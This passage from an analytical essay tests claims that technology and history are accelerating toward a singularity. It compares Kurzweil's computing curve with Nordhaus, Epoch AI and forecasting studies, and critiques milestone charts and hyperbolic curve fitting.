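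The appendix also derives the same curve from the value of networks. If a network is worth log(n) to each of its n users, growth follows a double exponential. If it is worth n to each user, as the engineer Bob Metcalfe proposed, growth is hyperbolic. Lee's and Kremer's population models differ in the same way.

### The computing chart

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers from throughout the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second each offered for $1,000 in constant dollars. The machines belong to five successive technologies, which he calls paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. As each technology approached its limits, the next replaced it.

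Moore's law belongs only to the fifth. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling about every two years. Tuomi points out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that people have since applied the name to processor speed, computing costs and even social change, often far beyond Moore's original assumptions.

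On a logarithmic scale, Kurzweil's 49 machines formed an upward bend instead of a straight line. He reported that computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The curve he fitted is

log10(S) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

where S is calculations per second per $1,000. Its doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2026. This is a slow acceleration, since it takes about 57 years for the growth rate to double.

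### Nordhaus's two centuries of costs

The economist William Nordhaus collected a larger sample in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which covers 253 devices, starting from calculation by hand. Because no single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, he linked addition times for the early machines to broader formulas for those built from the 1940s to the 1970s, and then to standard benchmark programs for later ones. To check the resulting index, he had a modern computer do simple additions and multiplications. It was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion times on his index.

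The table compares the doubling times implied by Nordhaus's cost figures with those of Kurzweil's curve at the middle of each period.

| Period | Doubling time, Nordhaus | Doubling time, Kurzweil's curve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | about 115 years | 3.1 years |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
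| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

Kurzweil and Nordhaus disagree most about the early years. Between 1900 and 1939, Kurzweil's curve rises about 4,700-fold, while Nordhaus's trend rises by about a quarter, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Nordhaus dates the break in the trend to 1944, though the data are not precise enough to distinguish that year from its neighbours. In 1946, a Japanese postal official with an abacus still beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator at a contest in Tokyo.

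Nordhaus warns that his early data are weak. He considers only 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940 reasonably well documented, and estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three. Errors of that size can't explain a gap of several thousandfold, but the selection of machines might, since Kurzweil chose famous ones while Nordhaus's regression uses 235 devices of all kinds.

Nordhaus's record since 1945 doesn't show a steadily rising rate either. Costs fell quickly at first, then more slowly until the mid-1980s, and then faster than ever. He could not explain the slow period. Overall, costs did fall faster after 1980, by 64% a year compared with 37% a year between 1945 and 1980. (These are logarithmic rates, so 64% means costs roughly halved each year.) But this acceleration came as a second jump, after a slowdown that a smooth curve misses.

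Kurzweil's essay and Jim Gray's *What Next?* (1999) both date from this second burst. Gray, a computer scientist, remarked that progress in computing seemed to be accelerating. Von Foerster and his co-authors had also published when the growth they were studying was near its fastest.

Nordhaus's figures also allow a check on Kurzweil's model. The growth rate of the fitted curve rises by 1.2% a year, so the model implies that spending on computing also grew by 1.2% a year. But computers, software and office equipment rose from 0.1% of the American capital stock in 1945 to 2.3% in 2000. That share grew by almost 6% a year, and the capital stock was growing as well. If spending had the effect the model assumes, computing should have accelerated far more than it did.

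### Six series that beat an exponential

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) makes the most careful statistical case for acceleration. It uses six series: information storage per unit of volume and per dollar, transmission capacity in total and per dollar, and calculations per second in total and per dollar. Five go back to the nineteenth century. Each series includes only record-breaking machines, so leaving out a machine that set no record doesn't change the series.

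"Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology" fitted four curves to each of six data series: an exponential, a hyperbola, a double exponential, and two exponentials joined at a break. The analysis also allowed for the tendency of neighbouring machines in a series to fall on the same side of the trend, which ordinary regression ignores. The exponential did not fit any of the six series adequately. The scale effect B, which would be zero under exponential growth, was significantly above zero in every series, so doubling times had shrunk. Koh and Magee, who assembled the data, had treated the trends as roughly exponential.

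Nagy and colleagues could not tell which of the other three shapes was right. With a penalty for extra parameters, the broken exponential scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the hyperbola scored better than the double exponential in four, but none of these differences was large enough to be decisive. The errors on the singularity dates were too large for the dates to be of practical use.

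This result supports the view that information technology improved faster in the late twentieth century than in the late nineteenth. It supports a law of acceleration less strongly, because a single jump in the 1940s would fit the data about as well. Garfinkel raised the same problem about the Industrial Revolution. The six series are also less independent than they look, because they cover three technologies, each measured in two ways. Nagy and colleagues caution that a curve fitted to the whole record may predict badly, and that the broken exponential gives no reason to rule out another break.

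### Forecasting dozens of technologies

The price of computing has fallen unusually fast. According to Nordhaus, the price of electricity fell by 6% a year relative to wages in its first half-century, while the price of computing fell by 47% a year in the six decades after the Second World War. A general law of accelerating returns should also hold for technologies that were not selected for their rapid progress.

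*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas for forecasting costs on 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronics and energy equipment. It applied each formula to the data available at a range of past starting years, then compared the forecasts with the costs that followed.

One of the formulas was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936. It relates cost to experience:

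cost = a·x^(−b)

Here x is the total number of units ever produced, and a and b are constants. With b = 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%. Wright's law performed slightly better than Moore's, but the two were close because production tends to grow exponentially. If x grows at a constant rate g, cost falls under Wright's law at the constant rate b·g, as in Moore's law.

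Under Wright's law, costs fall at an accelerating rate only if production grows faster than exponentially. In Kurzweil's model, the acceleration similarly depends on spending. In both cases, a forecaster who expects progress to accelerate has to explain what will keep demand growing fast enough.

Errors grow quickly with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the logarithmic error rises linearly, typically by 2.5% for each year ahead. For long forecasts, doubling the length roughly quadruples the logarithmic error.

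Farmer and Lafond explain such errors in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), a study of 53 technologies. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady downward drift. Each year it falls by an average amount, plus or minus a random shock of typical size K. Suppose someone estimates the average from the last m years and forecasts τ years ahead. In the simplest version, the variance of the error is

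K²·(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from the error in the estimated rate, which accumulates every year, so this term dominates at long horizons. With m = 5 and yearly shocks of about 10%, a typical forecast error is 11% after one year but a factor of 2.7 after twenty. In Farmer and Lafond's full model, shocks in successive years are positively correlated, which makes the errors larger still. The errors in their hindcasts were about as large as the theory predicts.

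These results favour constant rates, and a later review, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), also concludes that individual technologies improve exponentially over the long term. But neither hindcasting study directly tested a double exponential or a hyperbola, and a slow acceleration would be hard to detect in a few decades of noisy data. After ten years, Kurzweil's curve is only 1.4 times as high as an exponential that starts at the same level and rate in 2000. The long computing series and the wider samples are therefore compatible. For a forecast of a decade or so, the choice of curve matters less than estimating the current rate accurately.

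### Computing in 2025 and 2026

Transistor density now grows far more slowly than the 41% a year that Moore's law requires, which is a doubling every two years. When TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, announced its A14 manufacturing process in April 2025, it promised just over 20% more logic in the same area than its N2 process. N2 went into production in late 2025 and A14 was due in 2028, so the gain is about 6% a year. *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (Shilov, 2026) reports that A14 is developing faster than N2 did at the same stage. This could bring the date forward, but even if A14 arrived a year early, density growth would still be far below the old pace.

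Chipmakers are looking for other ways to increase density. The Belgian research centre imec's roadmap to 2038 relies more on smaller circuit cells and stacked transistors, according to Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. Kurzweil had expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over. The industry has moved roughly in that direction, but without the faster growth he expected.

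Price-performance has held up better than density. The research group Epoch AI divided the total computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them. From 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI (2026) was still giving that doubling time in November. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then about 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

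This record shows a steady rate of improvement overall, although the last eighteen months alone show a sharp acceleration. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as powerful, so performance per dollar also rose by about 49% a year. An earlier Epoch AI study, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found that the price-performance of AI chips doubled every 2.1 years, which is within the newer estimate's margin of error.

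The rate of improvement has fallen since the 1990s, when Nordhaus's doubling time was about a year, and has been roughly constant since the 2010s. The comparison is imperfect because Nordhaus measured whole computers, while Epoch AI measures the peak speed of specialised chips. Other records also point to a slowdown. Blok's *Trends in Computing* (2011) tracked the prices of computer components, and Blok kept adding data until 2021, by which time progress had slowed sharply.

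Kurzweil's curve projected about 10^17 calculations per second for $1,000 by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's average for the last quarter of that year comes to about 1.8 × 10^14 simple eight-bit operations per second for $1,000, more than 500 times fewer. Counting such simple operations favours the curve, though it is consistent with the essay, which assumed that cheap neural-network calculations would dominate after 2000. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still emphasised the exponential growth of price-performance but, according to *Halfway to the Singularity*, no longer attached numerical predictions to it.

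Some people still defend the super-exponential curve. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that recent figures cover only graphics chips, whose progress will slow, as it does in any single paradigm, before another replaces them. The post predicted that computing would become about 1,000 times cheaper by 2030, compared with 10 times under ordinary exponential growth, and described the data up to 2023 as essentially on trend.

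The post's example, a graphics card from 2023, offers less than a hundredth of what Kurzweil's formula gives for that year. A hundredfold miss is easy to overlook on a chart that covers more than twenty powers of ten. One commenter, a former chip designer, found that successive hundredfold improvements took six years up to 2003, nine years up to 2012, and eleven years up to the card in the post. The doubling time therefore lengthened from 0.9 to 1.4 to 1.7 years. A new paradigm could reverse this, but we can't predict from the past record when one will arrive.

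Higher spending has not yet restored the acceleration. Quarterly spending on the chips in Epoch AI's data rose about sixteenfold between early 2023 and late 2025, from $3.8 billion to $60 billion. In Kurzweil's model, the growth rate should rise in proportion to spending. AI chips are only one part of the computing industry, and new designs take years, so some of the effect may not have appeared yet. So far, the money has mainly gone toward buying more chips. The total computing power sold each quarter doubles every nine months, much faster than computing power per dollar.

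### Different measures of the same machines

Whether progress in computing is accelerating also depends on which measure one uses. The table gives doubling times for recent AI hardware, taken from Epoch AI's earlier study.

| Measure | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Calculations per second per dollar | 2.1 years |
| Calculations per second | 2.3 years |
| Calculations per unit of energy | 3.0 years |
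| Memory capacity | about 4 years |
| Memory bandwidth | about 4.1 years |

A program that spends most of its time waiting for data gains little from a faster processor, so its users see progress closer to the rates at the bottom of the table. The rate also depends on the type of calculation. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* cites estimates that computing per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years for general instructions and every 7.7 years for calculations with decimal fractions.

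Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, has nearly stopped rising. For decades, engineers could lower the voltage as transistors shrank, so chips ran faster without getting hotter. This relationship, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s. Nordhaus mentions an ordinary desktop processor from 2005 that ran at 3 gigahertz, and the fastest today reach only about twice that. Someone who chose clock speed as the measure of progress in 2000 would have seen rapid growth nearly stop, although computers kept improving by doing more calculations in parallel.

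Prices also include the seller's profit, which complicates comparisons. Epoch AI uses market prices for Nvidia's chips but production costs for Google's, which makes Google's look like better value. If competition cut Nvidia's margins, measured price-performance would rise without any change in the technology. Most such figures also leave out the cost of electricity and cooling, as Our World in Data notes about its own chart of graphics chips.

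Official statistics showed much slower progress than Nordhaus did. Between 1969 and 2004, the US government's price index for computers fell by 23% a year relative to other prices, while his measure fell by at least 50%. One reason is that the processor accounts for only some of a computer's price. In late 2005, the processor in an $809 Dell computer cost $218, and the price of the case, the disk drives and the assembly was falling much more slowly.

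The cost of using AI has fallen faster than any hardware measure would suggest. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark fell by a factor of five to ten each year, halving every four or five months. Better software accounts for much of the difference. They also note that much of the progress on the hardest benchmarks came from using more expensive models, so a buyer who always wants the best model may not pay less.

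None of these measures shows how much people benefit. Nordhaus argues that as computation became cheaper, people used it for less and less valuable tasks, so the value of an extra calculation probably fell about as fast as its cost. The price of computers was also already falling by more than a third a year around 1950, but for most of the twentieth century they were too small a part of the economy to affect its growth much.

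## Do lists of historical milestones show acceleration?

A technology's price series can't start before the technology exists. Some writers believe that acceleration is much older and is a feature of evolution in general, so they list turning points from the origin of life to the computer and check whether the gaps between them shrink.

### How the charts work

A milestone chart plots how long ago each event happened against the number of years until the next event on the list, with both axes logarithmic. The best-known example is Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity", from "The Six Epochs", the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Its intervals range from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points in between lie close to a straight line.

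If the line has a slope of one, each gap is the same fraction of the time left until the present. The gaps then shrink like the doubling times of a hyperbola, so the rate of events also follows a hyperbola. To get a future date, the author measures time back from an assumed singularity, t_c, instead of from the present, and picks the t_c that makes the line fit best.

Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential and writes that the rate of "paradigm shifts" doubles every decade. At that pace, the rate would have risen about a thousandfold between 1900 and 2000. But one of the lists he reprints has successive milestones in 1900, 1950 and 1995, which are 50 and 45 years apart.

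### Three analyses and several futures

That list comes from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, collected 302 dates from thirteen lists, including Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", an *Encyclopaedia Britannica* chronology and a list by the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. He merged them into 28 "canonical" milestones. He also assumed that all milestones are equally important, and defined importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity added is then

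ΔC = I/ΔT

where I is the common importance and ΔT is the gap. Modis had no separate measure of complexity, so his graph of rising complexity is the graph of shrinking gaps turned upside down.

The Moscow physicist Alexander Panov made a similar list at about the same time. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, starts from the origin of life and counts eighteen later "biospheric revolutions", ending with the information revolution of 1950. He fits the date of the nth event with

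t_n = t_c − T/α^n

where T is the length of the whole period, about four billion years, and α is the factor by which each phase is shorter than the one before. The best fit has α = 2.67 ± 0.15 and a singularity in 2004, give or take 15 years.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted hyperbolas to both series. With y as the number of milestones per year, the results were

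y = 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003 for Modis's list

y = 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01 for Panov's list

Both curves account for about 99.9% of the variation. Korotayev was struck that the two dates are within two years of each other and that Panov's matches the doomsday date predicted in 1960.

These authors disagree about what happens at the singularity. Kurzweil dates it to 2045 and expects technological change so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations* (Panov, 2015) describes the singularity as a crisis that a civilisation has to overcome to reach a later phase of development. In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, Nazaretyan (2017) expects a "polyfurcation", or branching into several possible futures, around the middle of the century.

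Korotayev and Modis expect a slowdown. World population stopped following a hyperbolic curve in the early 1970s, decades before the curve's singularity date, and Korotayev thinks that evolution as a whole has begun to slow in the same way. Modis prefers a logistic curve, on which the rate of change peaked around 1990. The charts can't settle this disagreement because everyone fits much the same points, and the forecasts differ only after the last one.

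### A steady history that looks like acceleration

Suppose one notable event happens every ten years for a million years, so history never speeds up. A historian lists these events but knows recent times in more detail, so an event's chance of being listed is inversely proportional to its age. The list will then contain the same number of events from each tenfold range of ages, which the table assumes is three.

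| Years ago | Events that happened | Events listed | Gaps after the listed events (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 90,000 | 3 | 536,000; 249,000; 115,000 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 9,000 | 3 | 53,600; 24,900; 11,500 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 900 | 3 | 5,360; 2,490; 1,150 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 90 | 3 | 536; 249; 115 |
| 10 to 100 | 9 | 3 | 54; 25; 12 |

Every gap is 54% of the event's age, so the points lie exactly on a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. In Korotayev's notation, the rate is 1.87 divided by the time remaining until the singularity, which falls on the day the historian made the list. The constant 1.87 is close to those for the two real lists, which also have between two and three events for every tenfold stretch of time. A list with more events over the same period would have a larger constant.

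The axes alone don't produce the slope, because the line would be flat if the historian had listed every event, or the same share from every period. But the gap after an event can't be longer than the event's age, because the next event on the list has also already happened. An event from 50 years ago, for example, can be followed by a gap of at most 50 years. So any list that runs from the distant past almost to the present must end with short gaps.

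In the series by Modis that Korotayev analysed, the gaps between milestones are 34% to 90% of the milestone's age, and typically 53%. Modis's way of merging the lists encourages this regularity. He sorted the 302 dates into time buckets that widen logarithmically with age, and chose the widths so that each bucket contained one cluster of events. Taking one milestone from each successive bucket would give roughly the same line for almost any record. Modis says the choice of widths became obvious when he plotted the dates. The clusters may be real, but the people who compiled the original lists also knew more about recent times.

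The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber raised this problem about his own version of the argument. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber (2006) found that the gaps between notable events seemed to be converging to zero within a few decades, then asked whether this was "just a by-product of the way humans allocate memory space to past events". Schmidhuber (2012) repeated the question for a record of more than 40,000 years. The constructed example shows that memory could have this effect, but not that memory is the whole explanation, since a history that really accelerated would give the same line.

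### What counts as one event?

Dobrolyubov, who also writes about history on this scale, argues that nature contains only changes, which people choose to describe as events. The emergence of *Homo sapiens*, for example, is one event in the history of the universe but a long process in the evolution of apes.

Modis's milestone for 1950 combines nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA. If the first nuclear chain reaction (1942), the transistor (1947) and the double helix (1953) were listed separately, they would be five and six years apart, and change around 1950 would appear about eight times as fast. Panov acknowledges that there is no exact method for selecting biospheric revolutions and calls his list a hypothesis.

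The format of a list can also determine the spacing of its milestones. Sagan compressed the history of the universe into one year, so each day stands for about 41 million years. In the version Modis used, almost all the gaps between consecutive milestones from 620 million to 41 million years ago are close to 40 million years. Modis noticed that Sagan seemed to be filling in the calendar day by day.

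The choice of subject also matters. Each of Modis's nine milestones between about 55 million and 100,000 years ago includes a step in the evolution of primates or humans, such as the first orangutan or the split between humans and chimpanzees. Three of the thirteen original lists cover only that lineage. A list about insects would include other events, which probably would not cluster towards the present in the same way.

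In the *Britannica* chronology, a single list that follows life more broadly, the gaps between events from the arrival of plants on land 420 million years ago to the mass extinction 66 million years ago are 50, 10, 20, 60, 50, 30, 60 and 74 million years. If anything, they get longer. Modis accepts that major events kept a fairly constant pace for almost 800 million years, up to about 20 million years ago, and treats the whole history as seven bursts of acceleration separated by steadier periods. This fits poorly with Kurzweil's claim of smooth acceleration and with a single hyperbola for four billion years.

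Panov's line also fails when he extends it backwards. It implies that the chemistry leading to life took five to seven billion years, but he cites evidence that it took less than 200 million years on Earth. He proposes that the chemistry took place on older planets and that life then spread through the Galaxy. This is possible, but a discrepancy of at least a factor of 25 would normally count against the line.

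### How the recent events set the date

Because the time axis is logarithmic and measures time before the singularity, moving the assumed singularity from 2000 to 2100 barely moves an event from a million years ago. Only the last few milestones can provide evidence for one date over the other.

A close fit does little to establish the date of the singularity. If we repeat Korotayev's calculation with Modis's dates, the curve accounts for more than 99.8% of the variation wherever we put the singularity between 2000 and 2100. The best-fitting date is also sensitive to how the milestones are dated and to the fitting method. Modis's last milestone, in 1995, is the internet together with the sequencing of the human genome. Dating it to 1985, when the internet already existed, makes the singularity roughly fifteen years earlier. Panov and Korotayev used essentially identical lists but got dates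 23 years apart, because one fitted the dates of the events and the other fitted the gaps between them.

Modis found that only one of his twelve outside lists, Sagan's, covered the twentieth century, and it had a single entry for that period. He says he added a list of his own partly to fill this gap. The date of the singularity therefore depends mainly on his choice of three or four modern events.

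Another of the lists in Kurzweil's charts, Richard Coren's thirteen "critical transitions", is dated back from the year 2140. The last two transitions, printing and digital computing, are therefore listed as 695 and 195 years ago.

Disagreements about older dates can be much larger and still barely show on a chart that covers ten powers of ten. The lists that Modis collected put the control of fire anywhere from 230,000 to 1.3 million years ago, and one dates writing to 40,000 years ago instead of about 5,000. Panov allows each of his dates to move by 30%.

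### How independent are the lists?

Defenders of the charts reply that people working independently found the same pattern. Kurzweil writes that the straight line does not depend on his selection of events, and as evidence he plots fifteen lists on one chart. He also published a list of sources, mostly scientific papers, for the dates in "Countdown to Singularity". The sources support the individual dates but don't explain why he included those events and not others.

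The fifteen lists amount to far fewer than fifteen independent sources. They are the thirteen that Modis used in 2002, one by Coren, and another by Modis. The thirteen include one of Modis's own, which he says the other twelve influenced. Two of those twelve come from the same conference volume, and Modis himself assigned the precise dates for three others, including Sagan's and Boyer's.

Nazaretyan makes a similar claim, saying that Australian, Russian and American researchers independently calculated a turning point around the middle of the century. Korotayev is sympathetic to the general idea but rejects this claim. He says that the Australian economic historian Graeme Snooks never calculated a singularity, that Kurzweil never fitted a curve to his chart, and that Panov's result was 2004.

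Korotayev's comparison of the Modis and Panov lists is the best version of the defence. He had serious doubts about both lists, including their selection and dating of events, and changed his mind only when the two fits turned out almost identical. Modis and Panov did not know of each other's work. Korotayev found no source that both had used, and the lists share only some events between 400 million and 150,000 years ago.

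The sources overlap slightly more than his comparison suggests, because it covers only the Russian version of Panov's article. The English version cites *Encyclopaedia Britannica* for the geological eras, as Modis also did for the history of life. More importantly, Panov took his periods of human history from the historian Igor Diakonov and the physicist Sergei Kapitza, who had both already argued that history was accelerating. Diakonov had written of a coming "singularity of history". Panov was therefore partly testing for acceleration in periods drawn up by people who had already argued for it.

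This also weakens the match with the doomsday equation. Korotayev cites a calculation by Alexey Fomin that world population grew 2.5- to 2.8-fold from each revolution to the next, close to the factor by which Panov's gaps shrink. But the work by Kapitza that Panov used was a theory of hyperbolic population growth, so one would expect the periods to be related to the population curve.

Even two lists with no common source could share the same bias. Modis and Panov both worked in Europe around 2000, knew far more about the last five centuries than about any earlier five, and were listing the steps that led to their own society. If that shared perspective is enough to space events evenly on a logarithmic scale, separate compilers will keep finding the same pattern, with a singularity near the year in which they write. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence that the pattern exists outside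 the lists, though it is good evidence that no one person invented it.

Some of the acceleration is surely real. Cultural change can be much faster than biological evolution, and the last two centuries brought more new technology than any two centuries of the Stone Age. But these facts imply only that the pace increased at some point. The lists add little reliable evidence that the increase followed a single law or is heading for a particular date.

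Later events can't easily test the pattern either, because someone still has to decide which of them are milestones. Starting from 1995, Korotayev's curve for Modis's list would put the next milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Modis's update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* reports that an exponential trend predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) recognises only one milestone since 1995, a combination of artificial intelligence, big data and social media dated to 2023. That 28-year gap is shorter than the 46-year gap before it, but Modis thinks the gaps have recently been shrinking more slowly. Someone who listed the smartphone, social media and several advances in AI as separate milestones could use the same years to show no slowing.

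## How much can a good fit prove?

A population series leaves less room for judgement than a list of milestones, because the forecaster doesn't choose which people to count. But a curve can match such a series closely and still be badly wrong about the future. The date of the singularity is often the least certain part of the fit, and changing it barely affects the usual measures of fit.

### The date and the exponent trade off

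The general hyperbola for population is N = K/(t_c − t)^k, where k is one divided by the scale effect B. Suppose we know only that the world had 1.0 billion people in 1800 and 3.0 billion in 1960. For any t_c after 1960, there is a k that takes the curve through both points:

k = ln 3 / ln((t_c − 1800)/(t_c − 1960))

If t_c is 2027, k is about 0.90. If t_c is 2100, k is about 1.44. The populations below are in billions.

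| Year | t_c = 2027, k = 0.90 | t_c = 2100, k = 1.44 |
|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 1500 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 1800 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1900 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| 2020 | 22.9 | 6.7 |

The two curves reach their singularities 73 years apart, but between 1800 and 1960 they never differ by more than 7%, which is about the typical error of the 1960 doomsday fit. Older data do little to distinguish them. Kremer's population figure for 1500, 425 million, lies between the two curves, and the error range for AD 1 is wide enough to include both.

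The trade-off arises because a hyperbola's growth rate is k/(t_c − t), so a later date with a larger k can give the same growth rate. Separating the date from k requires knowing how fast the growth rate itself is rising. In 1960, growth on the earlier curve rises from 1.34% to 1.36% within a year, and on the later curve from 1.03% to 1.04%. Nobody can measure world population precisely enough to see such yearly changes, so researchers have to estimate the date from slow changes over many decades.

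Published fits also pair later singularity dates with larger exponents. Von Foerster and his co-authors paired 2026 with a k of 0.99, while Johansen and Sornette paired 2078 with a k of about 1.9. When Johansen and Sornette fixed the date by hand for six stock indices, a later date always came with a larger exponent. The alternative in *End of the world in 2026?*, 2100 with a k of 1.17, was fitted by eye and fits less closely than it appears to, since its curve rises only 2.4-fold between 1800 and 1960, when population tripled.

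The trade-off also casts doubt on the small error margins reported in 1960. Roodman thinks von Foerster and his colleagues most likely estimated the date somewhat informally and then fitted the other constants with the date held fixed. If so, the margin of 0.009 on k leaves out most of the uncertainty, because k can look precise only when the date is held fixed.

### How uncertain a fitted date can be

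Researchers who try to predict stock market crashes have studied this problem in more detail, often using the hyperbola with an added wave that Johansen and Sornette applied to population. Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, fitted this curve to 834 days of Hong Kong's Hang Seng index before the 1987 crash. They found that changing some combinations of parameters affected the fit at least a billion times as much as changing others. Models with this property are called "sloppy", and the crash date was one of the sloppiest parameters.

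To test how this affected prediction, Brée and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial series from a curve with a known crash date, adding noise similar to that in the real index. The average fitted date converged on the true date about 60 trading days before the crash. But a real forecaster has only one series, and for a single series the standard deviation of the fitted date was about half the time remaining. The 95% range therefore ran from the day of the forecast to a date twice as far away as the crash.

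This was a favourable case, since the artificial data followed the curve and the 1987 crash fits it better than most crashes do. If the same ratio applied to the 1960 population fit, the standard deviation would be about 33 years instead of 5.5. The 33-year figure is only an illustration, because the ratio depends on the noise and the number of observations.

*Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, a defence of the method, accepts that dates from a plain power law are very sensitive to noise. It argues that adding a log-periodic wave helps because the fit can lock on to the oscillations. Brée and colleagues found that dropping the wave made the date only slightly less precise.

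### Why a high R² says little

Forecasters often support a curve with R², the share of the variation in the data that it accounts for. When data rise smoothly, almost any rising curve has a high R². For example, the 2100 hyperbola accounts for 98.6% of the variation in nine noise-free points from the 2027 hyperbola, one every 20 years from 1800 to 1960. The best-fitting exponential, which has no singularity, accounts for 97%. But by 2000 the exponential has reached only 3.8 billion people, compared with 6.8 billion on the 2027 hyperbola.

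The problem is visible in the errors before the forecast fails. The exponential is too low at the first three points, too high at the next five, and too low again at the last. Errors are serially correlated when they tend to resemble their neighbours, and a long run of errors in one direction often means the curve has the wrong shape.

In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman uses this to explain why fit means nothing without a model of the errors. Suppose someone proposes that

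y = f(t) + e

where f is a curve and e is whatever the curve misses. Any f then "fits", even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, because e absorbs the difference. The claim becomes testable only with an assumption about e, usually that the errors average zero and are independent of one another. Roodman's example is an S-curve that levels off in 1950 while the population keeps growing. Every later error is positive, so the assumption fails and the curve with it.

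Correlated errors also make a dataset less informative than it looks. In the artificial stock series, each day's error kept 94% of the previous day's. 834 such days provide only about as much information for estimating an average as 26 independent days, and a margin of error that ignores the correlation is almost six times too small.

Roodman's model failed this kind of test with yearly data after 1950, because the percentiles at which actual output fell within its predicted ranges were neither evenly spread nor independent. With one figure per decade, it passed the test for even spread, but he suspects the smaller sample only made failure harder to detect.

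As the slowdown in world population showed, growth rates are a stronger test than levels, because a level includes all the growth that came before. The two hyperbolas give the same population for 1960, but in one it is growing 30% faster.

Growth rates have the disadvantage of magnifying errors in the data. If two population estimates ten years apart are each wrong by 5% in opposite directions, the measured growth rate is off by about one percentage point a year, as much as the growth itself in 1960. For early periods, one therefore has to compare dates that are far apart. Christiano recommended this to Garfinkel in place of a regression on growth rates. Garfinkel preferred a regression with an explicit noise term, since a single fast millennium might be chance. Both arguments are reasonable, but there are too few reliable early figures for either method to give a firm answer.

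### Choices made before the fit

The choice of data series can matter more than anything in the equation. Roodman's method puts the median explosion in 2047 when fitted to world output and in 2175 when fitted to world population. When both output series are cut off in 2000, switching to De Long's figures moves the median from 2031 to 2022. Roodman reports all these results and gives reasons for preferring output, but a reader who saw only one result would get a false sense of precision.

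Analysts also have some freedom in choosing start and end dates. A stock market bubble is supposed to begin at the lowest price since the last crash, but Brée and colleagues note that a study of eight Hang Seng bubbles used later starting dates for half of them. Feigenbaum, a critic of the method, found that the wave in one series was no longer statistically significant without the last year of data. The method's defenders replied that the data closest to the crash are the most informative. This is true of a real singularity, but it also means the evidence can depend heavily on a few recent observations.

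Researchers can even choose what counts as success. One study found five bubbles in the American S&P 500 index between 1950 and 2008 and reported that all five came before well-known crashes. When Brée and colleagues defined a crash as a fall of more than 15% within 12 weeks, they counted twelve crashes, only two of which were among those that followed the five bubbles.

Transforming the data changes how much each observation counts. Least squares on raw population figures gives a 7% error in 1960 about 300 times the weight of a 7% error in AD 1, because the population was so much larger. Least squares on logarithms weights the two errors equally. Either method can be reasonable, but the fit depends on ancient data when logarithms are used and is largely unaffected by them when raw figures are used.

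The choice of curve family matters most. In March 2006, *The Economist* plotted the number of blades on a razor using only five data points, according to the passage quoted in Improbable Research's *Infinitesimal razor blades* (2006). If the number of blades followed a power law, increasing as a power of elapsed time, the 14-bladed razor would arrive in 2100. But the magazine thought the recent burst of new razors might point to a hyperbola.

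The hyperbola fits the recent data absurdly well. Razors with three, four and five blades came out in 1998, 2003 and 2006, and all three lie exactly on

blades = 60/(2018 − year)

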